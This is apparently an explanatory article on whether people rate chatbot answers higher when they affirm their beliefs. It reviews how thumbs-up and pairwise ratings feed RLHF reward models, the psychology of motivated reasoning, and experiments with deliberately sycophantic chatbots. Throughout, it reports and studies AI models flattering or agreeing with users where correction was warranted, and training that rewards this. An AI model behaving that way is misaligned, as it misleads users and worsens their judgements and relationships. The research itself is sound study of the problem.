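# How People Rate Chatbot Answers That Affirm or Challenge Their Own Beliefs

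## Who rates a chatbot's answer, and what the asker has at stake

Companies that run chatbots collect ratings of the answers and use them to train later versions. Some ratings come from paid workers and others from the asker, the person who put the question to the chatbot. People bring chatbots their business ideas, family quarrels and unfinished poems, so an asker who rates the reply is often rating a judgement of their own plans or work. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have studied whether people in that position give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. If they do, a chatbot trained on their ratings will learn to agree.

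In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper tells a chatbot that she is about to leave her job and open a bakery, and asks what to do first. She mentions that she has eight months of savings and that her friends have always said she is good at business. The site shows her two answers side by side. One calls the plan brave and well thought out, then explains leases, permits and suppliers. The other covers the same steps, but begins by warning that eight months may be too short for a new shop to start paying her a wage. It suggests a weekend market stall to test demand while she still has a salary. She gives the first answer a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down.

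The praise is an affirming answer, which endorses the asker's premise, plan or view of themselves. The doubt is a challenging answer, which disputes any of these. Her two clicks record which answer she liked, but not why. She may have disliked the worry about savings because she did not want to hear it, or because it didn't account for something she hadn't thought to mention, such as standing orders already promised by two cafés.

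### From a click to a trained model

A thumbs rating is the optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user gives a chatbot's answer. Most people never give one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar signal, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message, and found one on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which users bonded with the chatbot, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. Anyone who learns from such clicks therefore sees only a small and unusual sample of users' opinions.

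Researchers more often use pairwise comparison, in which a rater judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. This forces a choice and lets researchers count how often raters prefer the more agreeable answer. The agreement gap is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer is the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it is the less agreeable one. If the preferred answer in 100 comparisons is more agreeable 35 times, less agreeable 25 times and equally agreeable 40 times, the gap is 10 percentage points.

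In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of these comparisons, each with a different group of raters. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, real users vote on answers from different models. For HH-RLHF, a collection from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. Community Alignment, designed to capture differences in values, holds the choices of annotators in five countries. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick the answer they like, while a Community Alignment annotator may treat the same pair as a question about values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the measured preference depends partly on whom researchers ask and what they ask for.

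No company has enough human raters to grade every answer a model writes during training, so developers use human ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then use its scores to train the chatbot. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the usual method for data in which people compare two answers. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the difference between the two numbers represents how often people would prefer one answer to the other. In the most common version, a difference of zero means an even split, and a difference of one means that about 73% of judgements favour the higher-scoring answer.

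Developers then use the scores to train the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Training usually combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each affects how the model behaves. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too sycophantic.

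In the Meta experiment, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples of answers with and without hearts to predict how likely an answer was to get one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, a small weight or a larger weight alongside the scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared the versions in an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users receive a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Compared with no weight, the small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger weight raised it by 28%.

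Training on a reaction works in the sense that it produces more of that reaction, but no one learns why users clicked. If many bookkeepers prefer the praise, the reward model will score praise higher, whether they preferred it because it was accurate or because it was flattering.

### What the asker knows

An answer can also be rated by an independent annotator, someone who didn't ask the question. If a bakery owner asks about their own business, for example, the annotator has no personal reason to defend the bakery but also knows much less about it.

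Askers know what they meant, but the chatbot may not. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, that the assistant "rarely has complete knowledge of the user's intent, values, or context". An annotator who reads the transcript later is no better placed to know what the asker meant.

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, measured fairly directly how much this knowledge helps in judging web search results. They collected 23,530 real queries from paid assessors' own Google histories. They then showed pairs of result lists, one built to be worse on average, to the query's owner and five other assessors, without saying whose query it was. Owners picked the better list more reliably in all five experiments, though the difference was statistically significant in only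 three. The difference was largest for long queries where the worse list came from a search with one word missing, presumably because owners knew why they had included that word. For these queries, it took 24 owners to establish which list was better, compared with 43 non-owners.

Owners may have half remembered the better list in some of the experiments, because they had run these searches before and the list was Google's own top ten. In two experiments, Chouldechova and Mease built both lists from results further down the ranking, which makes recognition unlikely. Owners did significantly better in one of the two, and the saving in assessors was smaller, 19 against 24. The asker's advantage looks real but modest, at least for search.

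The gap between rater and asker may be larger when the subject is the asker's own state of mind. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions that writers reported for their own texts with the labels that outsiders assigned. Human annotators and language models both had significant trouble identifying what the writers had felt, though the humans did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. An annotator deciding whether a message about a divorce called for comfort or advice has to make the same kind of guess about the writer's feelings.

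Askers can also find out whether the advice worked. This is potentially their greatest advantage, but ratings probably capture little of it. Someone who asked for a fix to a spreadsheet formula can try it before rating the answer. But when the outcome matters most, askers mostly rate advice on how they expect it to turn out. The bookkeeper will not know for a year or more whether eight months of savings was enough, and by then she is unlikely to change her rating.

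### What the asker has at stake

Someone comparing two lists of links has little pride at stake, so the search experiments mainly show how the asker's knowledge affects ratings. When askers rate a chatbot's answer, their knowledge and their pride often both matter.

The asker's stake may be in a premise of the question, which they already believe and may not state outright. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. An accurate answer has to dispute that premise before it can address the rest of the question. An asker who accepts the correction also accepts that they were wrong, possibly for years and in front of other people.

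When a challenge concerns a plan, accepting it has more practical consequences. The bookkeeper may have told her employer about the bakery and looked at a lease. If the doubt about her savings is sound, she has to postpone the bakery or find more money. An answer that lets her keep her plan has some value to her on the day she reads it, even if it is wrong.

The asker's self-image can also be at stake, sometimes heavily, even in very small matters. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user wants an opinion on their haiku about fast food in a hotel room. The approved answer praises the poem's specificity, suggests a sensory detail and mentions that the lines do not follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The rejected answer only praises the poem. An annotator loses nothing by preferring the fuller critique, because the poem is someone else's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023)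 found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that the assistants of that time also responded to authorship, giving more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it.

Having someone other than the asker rate the answers removes these stakes, but the new rater may not be neutral. Shapira and colleagues note that a rater who shares the user's misconception will also prefer the answer that repeats it, and that a rater who doesn't share it may still favour the supportive answer because it seems kinder. They conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers (author-coupled labelling), but leave this for others to test.

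### Four reasons for a thumbs-up

Why, then, might the affirming answer get the higher rating? There are four possible reasons:

1. The answer is correct.
2. The asker reasonably infers that a source which agrees with her is reliable.
3. The answer is pleasant to receive.
4. The asker wants it to be true.

Rating an answer is motivated evaluation in the strict sense only when the rater judges it better or worse than the evidence warrants because of what they would like to be true.

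People most easily forget that a rater may prefer an affirming answer because it is correct. If the cafés really have promised their orders, the answer that backed the plan was the better one, and she was right to say so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues build their study on the distinction between agreeing with something valid and endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that warranted correction. They count only the second as a failure. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. Motivated evaluation is something the rater does, and either can occur without the other, as when a chatbot flatters a user who marks it down for flattery.

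An asker can rationally trust a chatbot more because it agrees with her, without any wishful thinking. Suppose she is 80% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good one, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time. She should expect a good chatbot to agree with her 74% of the time and a poor one 56%. If the chatbot agrees, she should raise her estimate that it is the good one from 50% to about 57%. If it disagrees, she should lower that estimate to about 37%. The calculation is the same when her 80% confidence is misplaced, so she can reason soundly and still trust a chatbot more after it gives a wrong answer.

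People can enjoy a compliment without believing it, so a heart reaction to a cheerful sign-off doesn't show what they believe. When Han and colleagues read the responses from chatbot versions trained to earn heart reactions, the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, and they warn that their reward model mainly captures tone. They also found that it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, since users rarely respond warmly to being turned away.

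The wish is hardest to identify because it is easily mistaken for one of the others. In another example from the Model Spec, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. OpenAI rejects the reply that she surely will if he is truly sorry, because it considers this a lie told to reduce his anxiety. Suppose he gives that reply a thumbs-up. If he knows that no chatbot could tell and he simply felt better for a minute, he rated it for comfort. If he came away thinking it was a sound assessment of his girlfriend, his hopes had raised his opinion of the answer, which is motivated evaluation. The thumbs-up is the same in both cases, so one would have to ask him separately whether the reply was accurate and whether it was nice to read, and even then he might not know.

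Most studies measure the sum of the four, but some separate out one part. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label whether each claim is valid, so they can show an agreement gap of 14.5 points in HH-RLHF on valid factual claims, which may reflect only a preference for correct answers. Sharma and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how matching the user's beliefs affects preferences, while holding truthfulness, empathy and other qualities constant. After either adjustment, the remaining preference still mixes wishful judgement with sensible inference about who is reliable. To separate those two, a researcher would need information that recorded ratings lack: how confident the asker was beforehand, and ratings from people who hold the same belief with the same confidence but do not care whether it is true.

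## Why people rate agreeable information higher

Psychologists once took it for granted that people believe what they want to believe. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every experiment offered as proof had another explanation, which was that people might have drawn the conclusions that suited them because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Kunda (1990) reviewed the evidence in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* and concluded that wishes do affect judgement, though some of the best-known experiments cannot show this by themselves.

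### Rating the same evidence from opposite sides

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates two supposed studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. Some of the students favoured capital punishment and others opposed it. One study seemed to show that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't, and the two used different methods. Students on both sides found the procedures and results of the study that agreed with them more convincing. They criticised the other study for its small sample, non-random selection or lack of controls. These are reasonable objections, but Kunda points out that whether a student raised them depended on the study's conclusion, not its methods.

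The experimenters gave the students criticisms and counterarguments, so the students did not come up with all these objections themselves. After reading one study, but before seeing criticisms of it, students in both camps moved towards its conclusion. Kunda takes this to mean that people will accept unwelcome evidence if they can't refute it. If she is right, the bookkeeper may well accept the warning that eight months of savings may be too little if no reply comes to mind.

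Lord and colleagues also reported that the students ended up further apart than they began, but later research supports this claim less well than the one about ratings. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, object that the students only said their attitudes had become more extreme, and that several attempts to find the change by measuring attitudes before and after had failed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concludes that people do become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but infrequently. The bias in ratings is easier to reproduce. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people's assessments of essays on two controversial issues were substantially biased towards their own side.

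Scientific training doesn't remove the effect. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) ran a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and an experimental survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. Among the graduate students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

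Taber and Lodge looked more closely at how people judge arguments. They ran two experiments on attitudes to gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses. Each student rated the strength of four arguments in favour and four against on a scale from 0 to 100. The arguments came from campaign groups and political parties. Taber and Lodge edited them to similar length and difficulty, and other students had found the two sides about equally strong. The researchers repeatedly told participants to set their feelings aside, and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

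Taber and Lodge found that participants rated arguments for their own side higher. They scored each person's attitude from 0 to 1, and put the balance of that person's ratings (the total for the supporting arguments minus the total for the opposing ones) on the same scale. The balance was 0.33 to 0.47 higher at the most supportive attitude than at the most hostile, depending on the issue and the experiment. Among the third of participants who knew most about politics, the difference was 0.48 to 0.67. Among the third who knew least, it was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.

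The computer secretly timed how long participants spent on each argument. On average they spent a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was much larger, at 25–50% of the reading time, among participants with the most political knowledge or the strongest attitudes. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked participants to write down their thoughts about four of the arguments. Participants wrote far more thoughts about the opposing arguments, nearly all of them attacks, and mostly left the agreeable ones unchallenged.

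The people who put the most effort into reading a challenging argument were often the ones looking hardest for flaws in it, so a careful reader can still give it a low rating.

### How a wish gets into a judgement

In her account of motivated reasoning, Kunda distinguishes between accuracy goals, where someone wants to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, and directional goals, where someone wants to reach a particular conclusion. Because people cannot simply decide to believe what they would like to be true, someone with a directional goal still tries to be rational and looks for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer.

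Bias arises when people look for reasons to justify the conclusion they want. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and don't notice that they are recalling only part of what they know. In two experiments that Kunda describes, researchers led some participants to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. In one experiment, those led to value introversion recalled more memories of their own introverted behaviour than the others did, and in the other they recalled such memories faster. The memories may all have been real, but the participants had searched for them selectively.

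The bookkeeper might go through the same process when she reads the warning about her savings. She thinks of a café owner who started with less and did well, and of a friend who said she was good with figures, but not of the two shops on her street that closed in their first year. If asked to explain her thumbs-down, she could sensibly say that the chatbot was too cautious and didn't know her circumstances. She would mean it, and a stranger who heard only her reasons might agree.

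People sometimes fail to find reasons for the conclusion they want, and then, on Kunda's account, they accept the one they did not want. In the introversion experiments, extraverts saw themselves as less extraverted when introversion seemed desirable, but they still considered themselves extraverts. This suggests that ratings of a chatbot's answers will depend on how easily the asker can dispute them. An asker who is told that her novel is slow can decide that the chatbot does not like literary fiction, but she has few grounds for disputing a correction to her addition.

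People also seem to demand less evidence for a welcome conclusion than for an unwelcome one. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) demonstrated this with a fake medical test, which the blog Decision Science News describes in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. They told participants the test was for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who hoped for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

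In another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence from a series of mostly unflattering cards and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. According to Decision Science News, participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept turning them over in search of something nice to say.

The saliva test is an example of wishful judgement, but people's prior beliefs about their health could also explain the result. Kunda discusses earlier experiments in which participants told they had a fictitious enzyme deficiency rated the test as less accurate, and the condition as less serious, than those told they did not. She notes that college students tend to assume they are healthier than average. If so, they had grounds to doubt a test that found something wrong with them, whether or not they were frightened.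 Similarly, someone who expects to be healthy, and believes that healthy people's strips turn green, has reason to wait a little longer for the paper strip to change colour.

### Agreement as a clue to reliability

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) developed this alternative explanation into an economic model of the news. Readers in the model are rational but do not know how good each outlet is, so they think better of an outlet when its reports match what they already expected. Outlets want a reputation for quality, so they slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs.

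Suppose again that an asker is 80% sure of a claim, but that her source is now equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or no better than a coin flip. A reliable source agrees with her when both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), for a total of 74% of the time. A coin-flip source agrees with her 50% of the time. If the source agrees, the probability that it is reliable rises from 50% to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%.

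She also has reason to give the disagreeing answer itself a low rating, whatever she wants to be true. Averaged over the two possibilities, the source is right 70% of the time, so its disagreement should lower her confidence in the claim from 80% to about 63%, which still leaves the answer more likely wrong than right in her view. By the same reasoning, a second asker who is 80% sure of the opposite would trust the source in exactly the cases where the first distrusts it. If the students in the death-penalty experiment reasoned this way, they would have split along the same lines even if they didn't care which side was right.

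The effect grows with the asker's confidence in her belief. An asker who has no idea whether a claim is true learns nothing about the source's reliability from its answer. One who is 95% sure should raise her estimate that the source is reliable to about 63% if it agrees with her, and lower it to about 22% if it disagrees. Koehler found a larger effect among graduate students with stronger beliefs, and Taber and Lodge found the same among the participants who felt most strongly. A calm reasoner would show this pattern too, so it need not be a sign of emotional attachment.

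This simple version of the rational explanation does not explain why people would become more extreme after seeing evidence on both sides, as Lord and colleagues' students said they had. Suppose the asker hears from two sources of this kind, one that agrees with her and one that disagrees. She should put the chance that the first is reliable at about 55% and the second at about 26%, so she gives them very different ratings. But the two answers cancel out as evidence about the claim, so she is still 80% sure of it.

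Even if people do become more extreme, that would not prove that they reason wishfully. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that groups can move further apart on the same mixed evidence while everyone evaluates it without bias. Taber and Lodge favour the motivated explanation, but they allow that an attitude someone has thought about for years may deserve more trust than a new argument from a political opponent. They worry about people who distort new information until it always supports what they already believed, because nothing could correct them. The asker in the example can still be corrected, because each disagreement makes her less sure of herself, and enough disagreements from independent sources would change her mind.

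In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slanted reporting can leave everyone in the market worse off, including the readers whose reasonable judgements encourage it. The slant is less severe when readers get independent evidence of what happened, and competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce it. By the same logic, people should be much harder to mislead on questions like the spreadsheet formula, where they can try the answer at once, than on whether a friend was right to be angry.

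### Changing the stake and leaving the belief alone

To test whether people rate a conclusion higher because they want it to be true or because they already think it is likely, a researcher has to vary the first without changing the second. Comparing opponents and supporters of the death penalty does not do this, because the two groups differ in both their wishes and their prior beliefs.

Kunda describes a 1989 experiment she ran with William Klein that comes close to the ideal. Participants expected to play a history trivia game with another person, and first saw him answer every question in a sample correctly. Some expected him to be their partner, and so presumably hoped he was good, while the rest expected him to be their opponent and presumably hoped he wasn't. Learning which side he would be on gave them no information about how much history he knew, and both groups had a stake in his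 ability.

After seeing a player get a perfect score, prospective partners rated his knowledge of history higher than prospective opponents did. The opponents also thought that luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student was better at it, both of which make a perfect score less impressive. They could not dismiss the score completely, and still judged him to be above average. Since the two groups saw the same performance and had no other reason to disagree about it, the difference in their ratings is good evidence of motivated evaluation.

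Kunda had tried another approach in 1987, with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. A prior belief that caffeine was safe probably doesn't explain this, because men who consumed a lot of it presumably believed the same and were no more sceptical than other men. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risks as serious, so the people who doubted it were those who had something to lose if it was true.

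This design is weaker than the trivia game because Kunda could not assign people to drink coffee. It works only if men and women with the same habits started with the same beliefs. In a later experiment, Kunda and B. R. Sherman had some participants read that caffeine made a serious disease progress faster and others read that it slowed the disease. Heavy caffeine consumers were less persuaded by the first claim, and light consumers by the second. When asked to list strengths of the study's methods, participants who had reason to dislike its conclusion listed fewer. They still rated its stronger features above its weaker ones, but rated all of them lower than other participants did.

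The opposite approach is to vary what people believe about topics in which they have little personal stake. In *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, one group read evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and another read evidence that they were warm-blooded. Few people have a personal stake in which theory is true, but participants came to believe strongly in the one they had read about, and that belief then influenced how they evaluated data. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people what they thought a study would find before showing them a report of it. People whose beliefs were confirmed by the report rated the study's methods more highly. Some may have enjoyed being right, so a small wish to be right could still have influenced their ratings, but they had much less at stake than someone who has just learned that their coffee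 may be harming them.

Both explanations therefore seem to apply. People mark down information that conflicts with their beliefs even when little depends on it, and they mark down information that would be bad for them if true even when it doesn't conflict with their beliefs. None of these experiments shows how much each contributes to an ordinary rating.

A similar test with a chatbot would be fairly easy to design. A researcher could recruit people who are all about 80% sure that eight months of savings is enough to open a bakery. The researcher would promise a random half a bonus if a panel of accountants agrees with them, and promise the other half the same bonus if the panel disagrees. Everyone would then rate the same answer, which warns that eight months is too short. If the first half rated it lower, the bonus would be the reason, since both halves began with the same belief. Simply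 comparing ratings of an affirming answer and a challenging one would not separate the effect of how welcome an answer is from the effect of how plausible it seems.

### Authors who rate their own reviewers

Unlike the trivia players and coffee drinkers, researchers who submit papers to a conference read judgements of their own work, which is a less artificial stake than a bonus. Other researchers review each paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked people at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, to rate the quality of these reviews on a seven-point scale. They collected 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews. About 3,400 of the raters were authors rating the reviews of their own papers. The rest were other reviewers, the senior reviewers who oversaw them, and outside experts who had not handled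 the paper.

Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that were more favourable to their papers. The other three groups of raters showed no strong trend of this kind. The difference does not prove that authors were biased, because favourable reviews might have been longer or better on the papers that authors chose to rate. Goldberg and colleagues therefore matched pairs of reviews that the same author had rated for the same paper, one recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection. The longer review in each pair was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one. At least two non-authors had also rated each review, and their average ratings for the two were within one point of each other.

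This left 418 pairs. Authors gave the favourable review the higher rating 82% of the time, counting each tie as half, and the average difference was 1.4 points out of seven. On five-point scales, they also rated the favourable reviewer about one point higher for understanding the paper, for covering what a review should cover, for supporting claims and for giving constructive feedback. The authors gained nothing by rating favourable reviews higher, since their ratings did not affect the reviewers or whether the conference accepted their papers.

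In a separate randomised trial, Goldberg and colleagues found that padding a review raised its ratings, so they had good reason to control for length. They padded ten reviews with repeated headings, summaries and other text that added nothing, which increased the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly assigned 458 outside experts to rate either an original or a padded version. The originals received an average of 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. People with no stake in a paper therefore also reward features unrelated to a review's quality, though this effect was less than half the gap between authors' ratings of favourable and unfavourable reviews.

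The trial randomised only the padding, not whether authors received good or bad news, so the evidence on authors depends on how well the matching worked. The outside ratings in each pair differed by at most one point, so differences in quality as outsiders judged it cannot explain the whole 1.4-point gap. But when two people rated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better roughly three times in ten. Because outsiders' judgements are this unreliable, some of the reviews that recommended rejection may have been worse than their outside ratings suggest.

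Authors also know their papers better than anyone else, and may have caught mistakes in the unfavourable reviews that outsiders missed. An author who has good reason to think a paper is sound can reasonably infer that a reviewer who wants to reject it has not understood it. The matching accounts for the quality that others could see, but not for the author's knowledge or confidence. Ratings from colleagues who know the paper as well and think as highly of it, but who did not write it, would show how much of the gap comes from having written it.

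## Experiments in which people rate agreeing and disagreeing chatbots

Researchers who work with chatbots can choose who gets an agreeing answer, whereas Goldberg and colleagues could not choose which authors got good news about their papers. The researchers write the system prompt, a hidden instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts. They can use one prompt to make a model agree with the user and another to make the same model argue, then randomly assign each person one version to rate. If the ratings differ by more than chance would produce, something in the chatbots' answers caused the difference, though it can be hard to say what.

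Most of these researchers call the agreeing chatbot "sycophantic". It usually had instructions to agree with everyone, so some of the people it agreed with were probably right.

### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. They registered their plans before collecting the data. For the first two experiments, they took four disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In all four, the voters had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side.

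Each participant imagined having written one post and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what the poster had done. Participants did not know how the forum had voted. They wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, then rated how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the reply's quality, their trust in whoever had written it, and how likely they were to return with similar questions.

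The first experiment also varied the style of the reply, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In the second, everyone read a reply in the neutral style, but Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they asked for ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone. The affirming chatbot in this experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

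The table shows how much higher or lower people rated affirming replies, in points on a seven-point scale. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, style varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
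| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the quality of affirming replies 9–15% higher than that of disapproving ones, a consistent but moderate advantage. They did not reject the chatbot that criticised them. In the live chat, affirmation raised people's stated likelihood of returning by 13%, which implies that the disapproving chatbot still averaged about 4.7 out of 7 on that measure.

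The replies had larger effects on how people saw the quarrel. Among those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those who read an affirming one. A developer who looked only at the ratings would choose the reply that made people less willing to reconcile. This looks like a bad outcome in the imagined quarrels, because the forum had blamed the author. No one outside the real conflicts had judged them, so some participants in the live chat may have had nothing to apologise for.

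The imagined quarrels give better evidence than the live chat on whether people prefer affirming answers simply because those answers are correct. In the quarrels, the affirming reply contradicted the forum's verdict, so correctness is unlikely to explain its higher ratings unless the forum was wrong. In the live chat, the affirming answer may often have been correct.

However, participants rated the reply after it had influenced them. In the first experiment, those who read the affirming reply ended up about two points more certain that they were right. People persuaded by a reply will think it accurate and rate it highly, even if they had no particular wish to hear it. To find out whether people rate a reply lower for contradicting what they already thought, researchers would also have to ask for their opinion of the quarrel before showing them the reply.

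Affirmation had at least as large an advantage when people imagined a quarrel as when they discussed their own. The two kinds of experiment differ in too many ways to compare directly, but if hurt pride were the main cause, the effect would probably be larger in real conflicts. Participants may have sided with the post's author because they had read only that person's account. Researchers could test this by showing the same posts and replies to people who read them as outsiders.

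In the second experiment, ratings also depended on who participants thought had written the reply. When they thought it was a person rather than a chatbot, they rated the same text 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for integrity. The label had no significant effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People who trusted the supposed chatbot less were influenced by it just as much.

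### Enjoyment, understanding and useful advice

People who call a reply "high quality" might mean that it was accurate, that it was kind, or that they enjoyed reading it. Two groups of researchers tried to separate these meanings.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political conversations with a total of 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and another with a chatbot instructed to question their views and open them up to other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a fourth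 talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people, a newer model and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Participants consistently preferred the agreeing chatbot to the disagreeable one and chose to interact with it. A single brief conversation with either chatbot also changed their views slightly. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that, compared with the control group, attitudes became 2.68 percentage points more extreme after a conversation with the agreeing chatbot and 2.28 points less extreme after one with the disagreeable chatbot. The agreeing chatbot made people 4.04 points more certain of their views, while the disagreeable one made them less certain.

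In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested which part of the agreement people liked. They assigned 1,183 people to agreeing or disagreeable chatbots, some of which offered facts about the issue while others only validated or disagreed. Validation made the conversations enjoyable. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for the change in people's attitudes. When the chatbots offered no facts, the agreeing and disagreeable versions left attitudes equally extreme. People's enjoyment was therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot had influenced them.

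This experiment comes closer to isolating the pleasure of receiving an answer than any of the other three reasons for a high rating. People enjoyed agreement from a chatbot that offered no facts and so gave them little to check for accuracy. They also tended to see the agreeing chatbots as unbiased, so people who gave a high score for enjoyment may also have sincerely believed the chatbot was fair.

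In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 Americans to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and discuss it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. Participants used the versions in random order, labelled only A, B and C, and then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to.

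Participants chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random. Neither of the other two versions got more than about a quarter of the choices. People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than the rest to say it had understood them best. Compared with those who chose the challenging version, they more often said their choice was the easiest to talk to and less often said it gave the most objective advice. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice.

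Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people did not choose the sycophantic version for the quality of its advice. The result on usefulness supports this only indirectly, because people who chose that version were about as likely to mention useful advice as people who chose something else. Some people in every group may still have cared a lot about the advice.

Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence. In it, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version, and Ibrahim and colleagues then asked them how much of each kind of support they had received. The differences between the versions are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary between people. The sycophantic version scored 0.73 standard deviations higher for recognising people's strengths and validating them, 0.54 higher for understanding and care, and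 0.39 higher for giving them confidence about what to do next. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, which is not statistically significant.

However, the ratings depend on how the question is worded. In a three-week study with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned some participants to one of the three versions for 12 conversations, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants with the sycophantic version rated their conversations as more helpful than did participants with the neutral or challenging version. If people call a conversation helpful because it made them feel understood, they will rate the agreeing chatbot as more helpful even when they think its practical advice was no better. Talking to an agreeing chatbot may also make people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Participants with the sycophantic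 version rated that satisfaction at 5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version.

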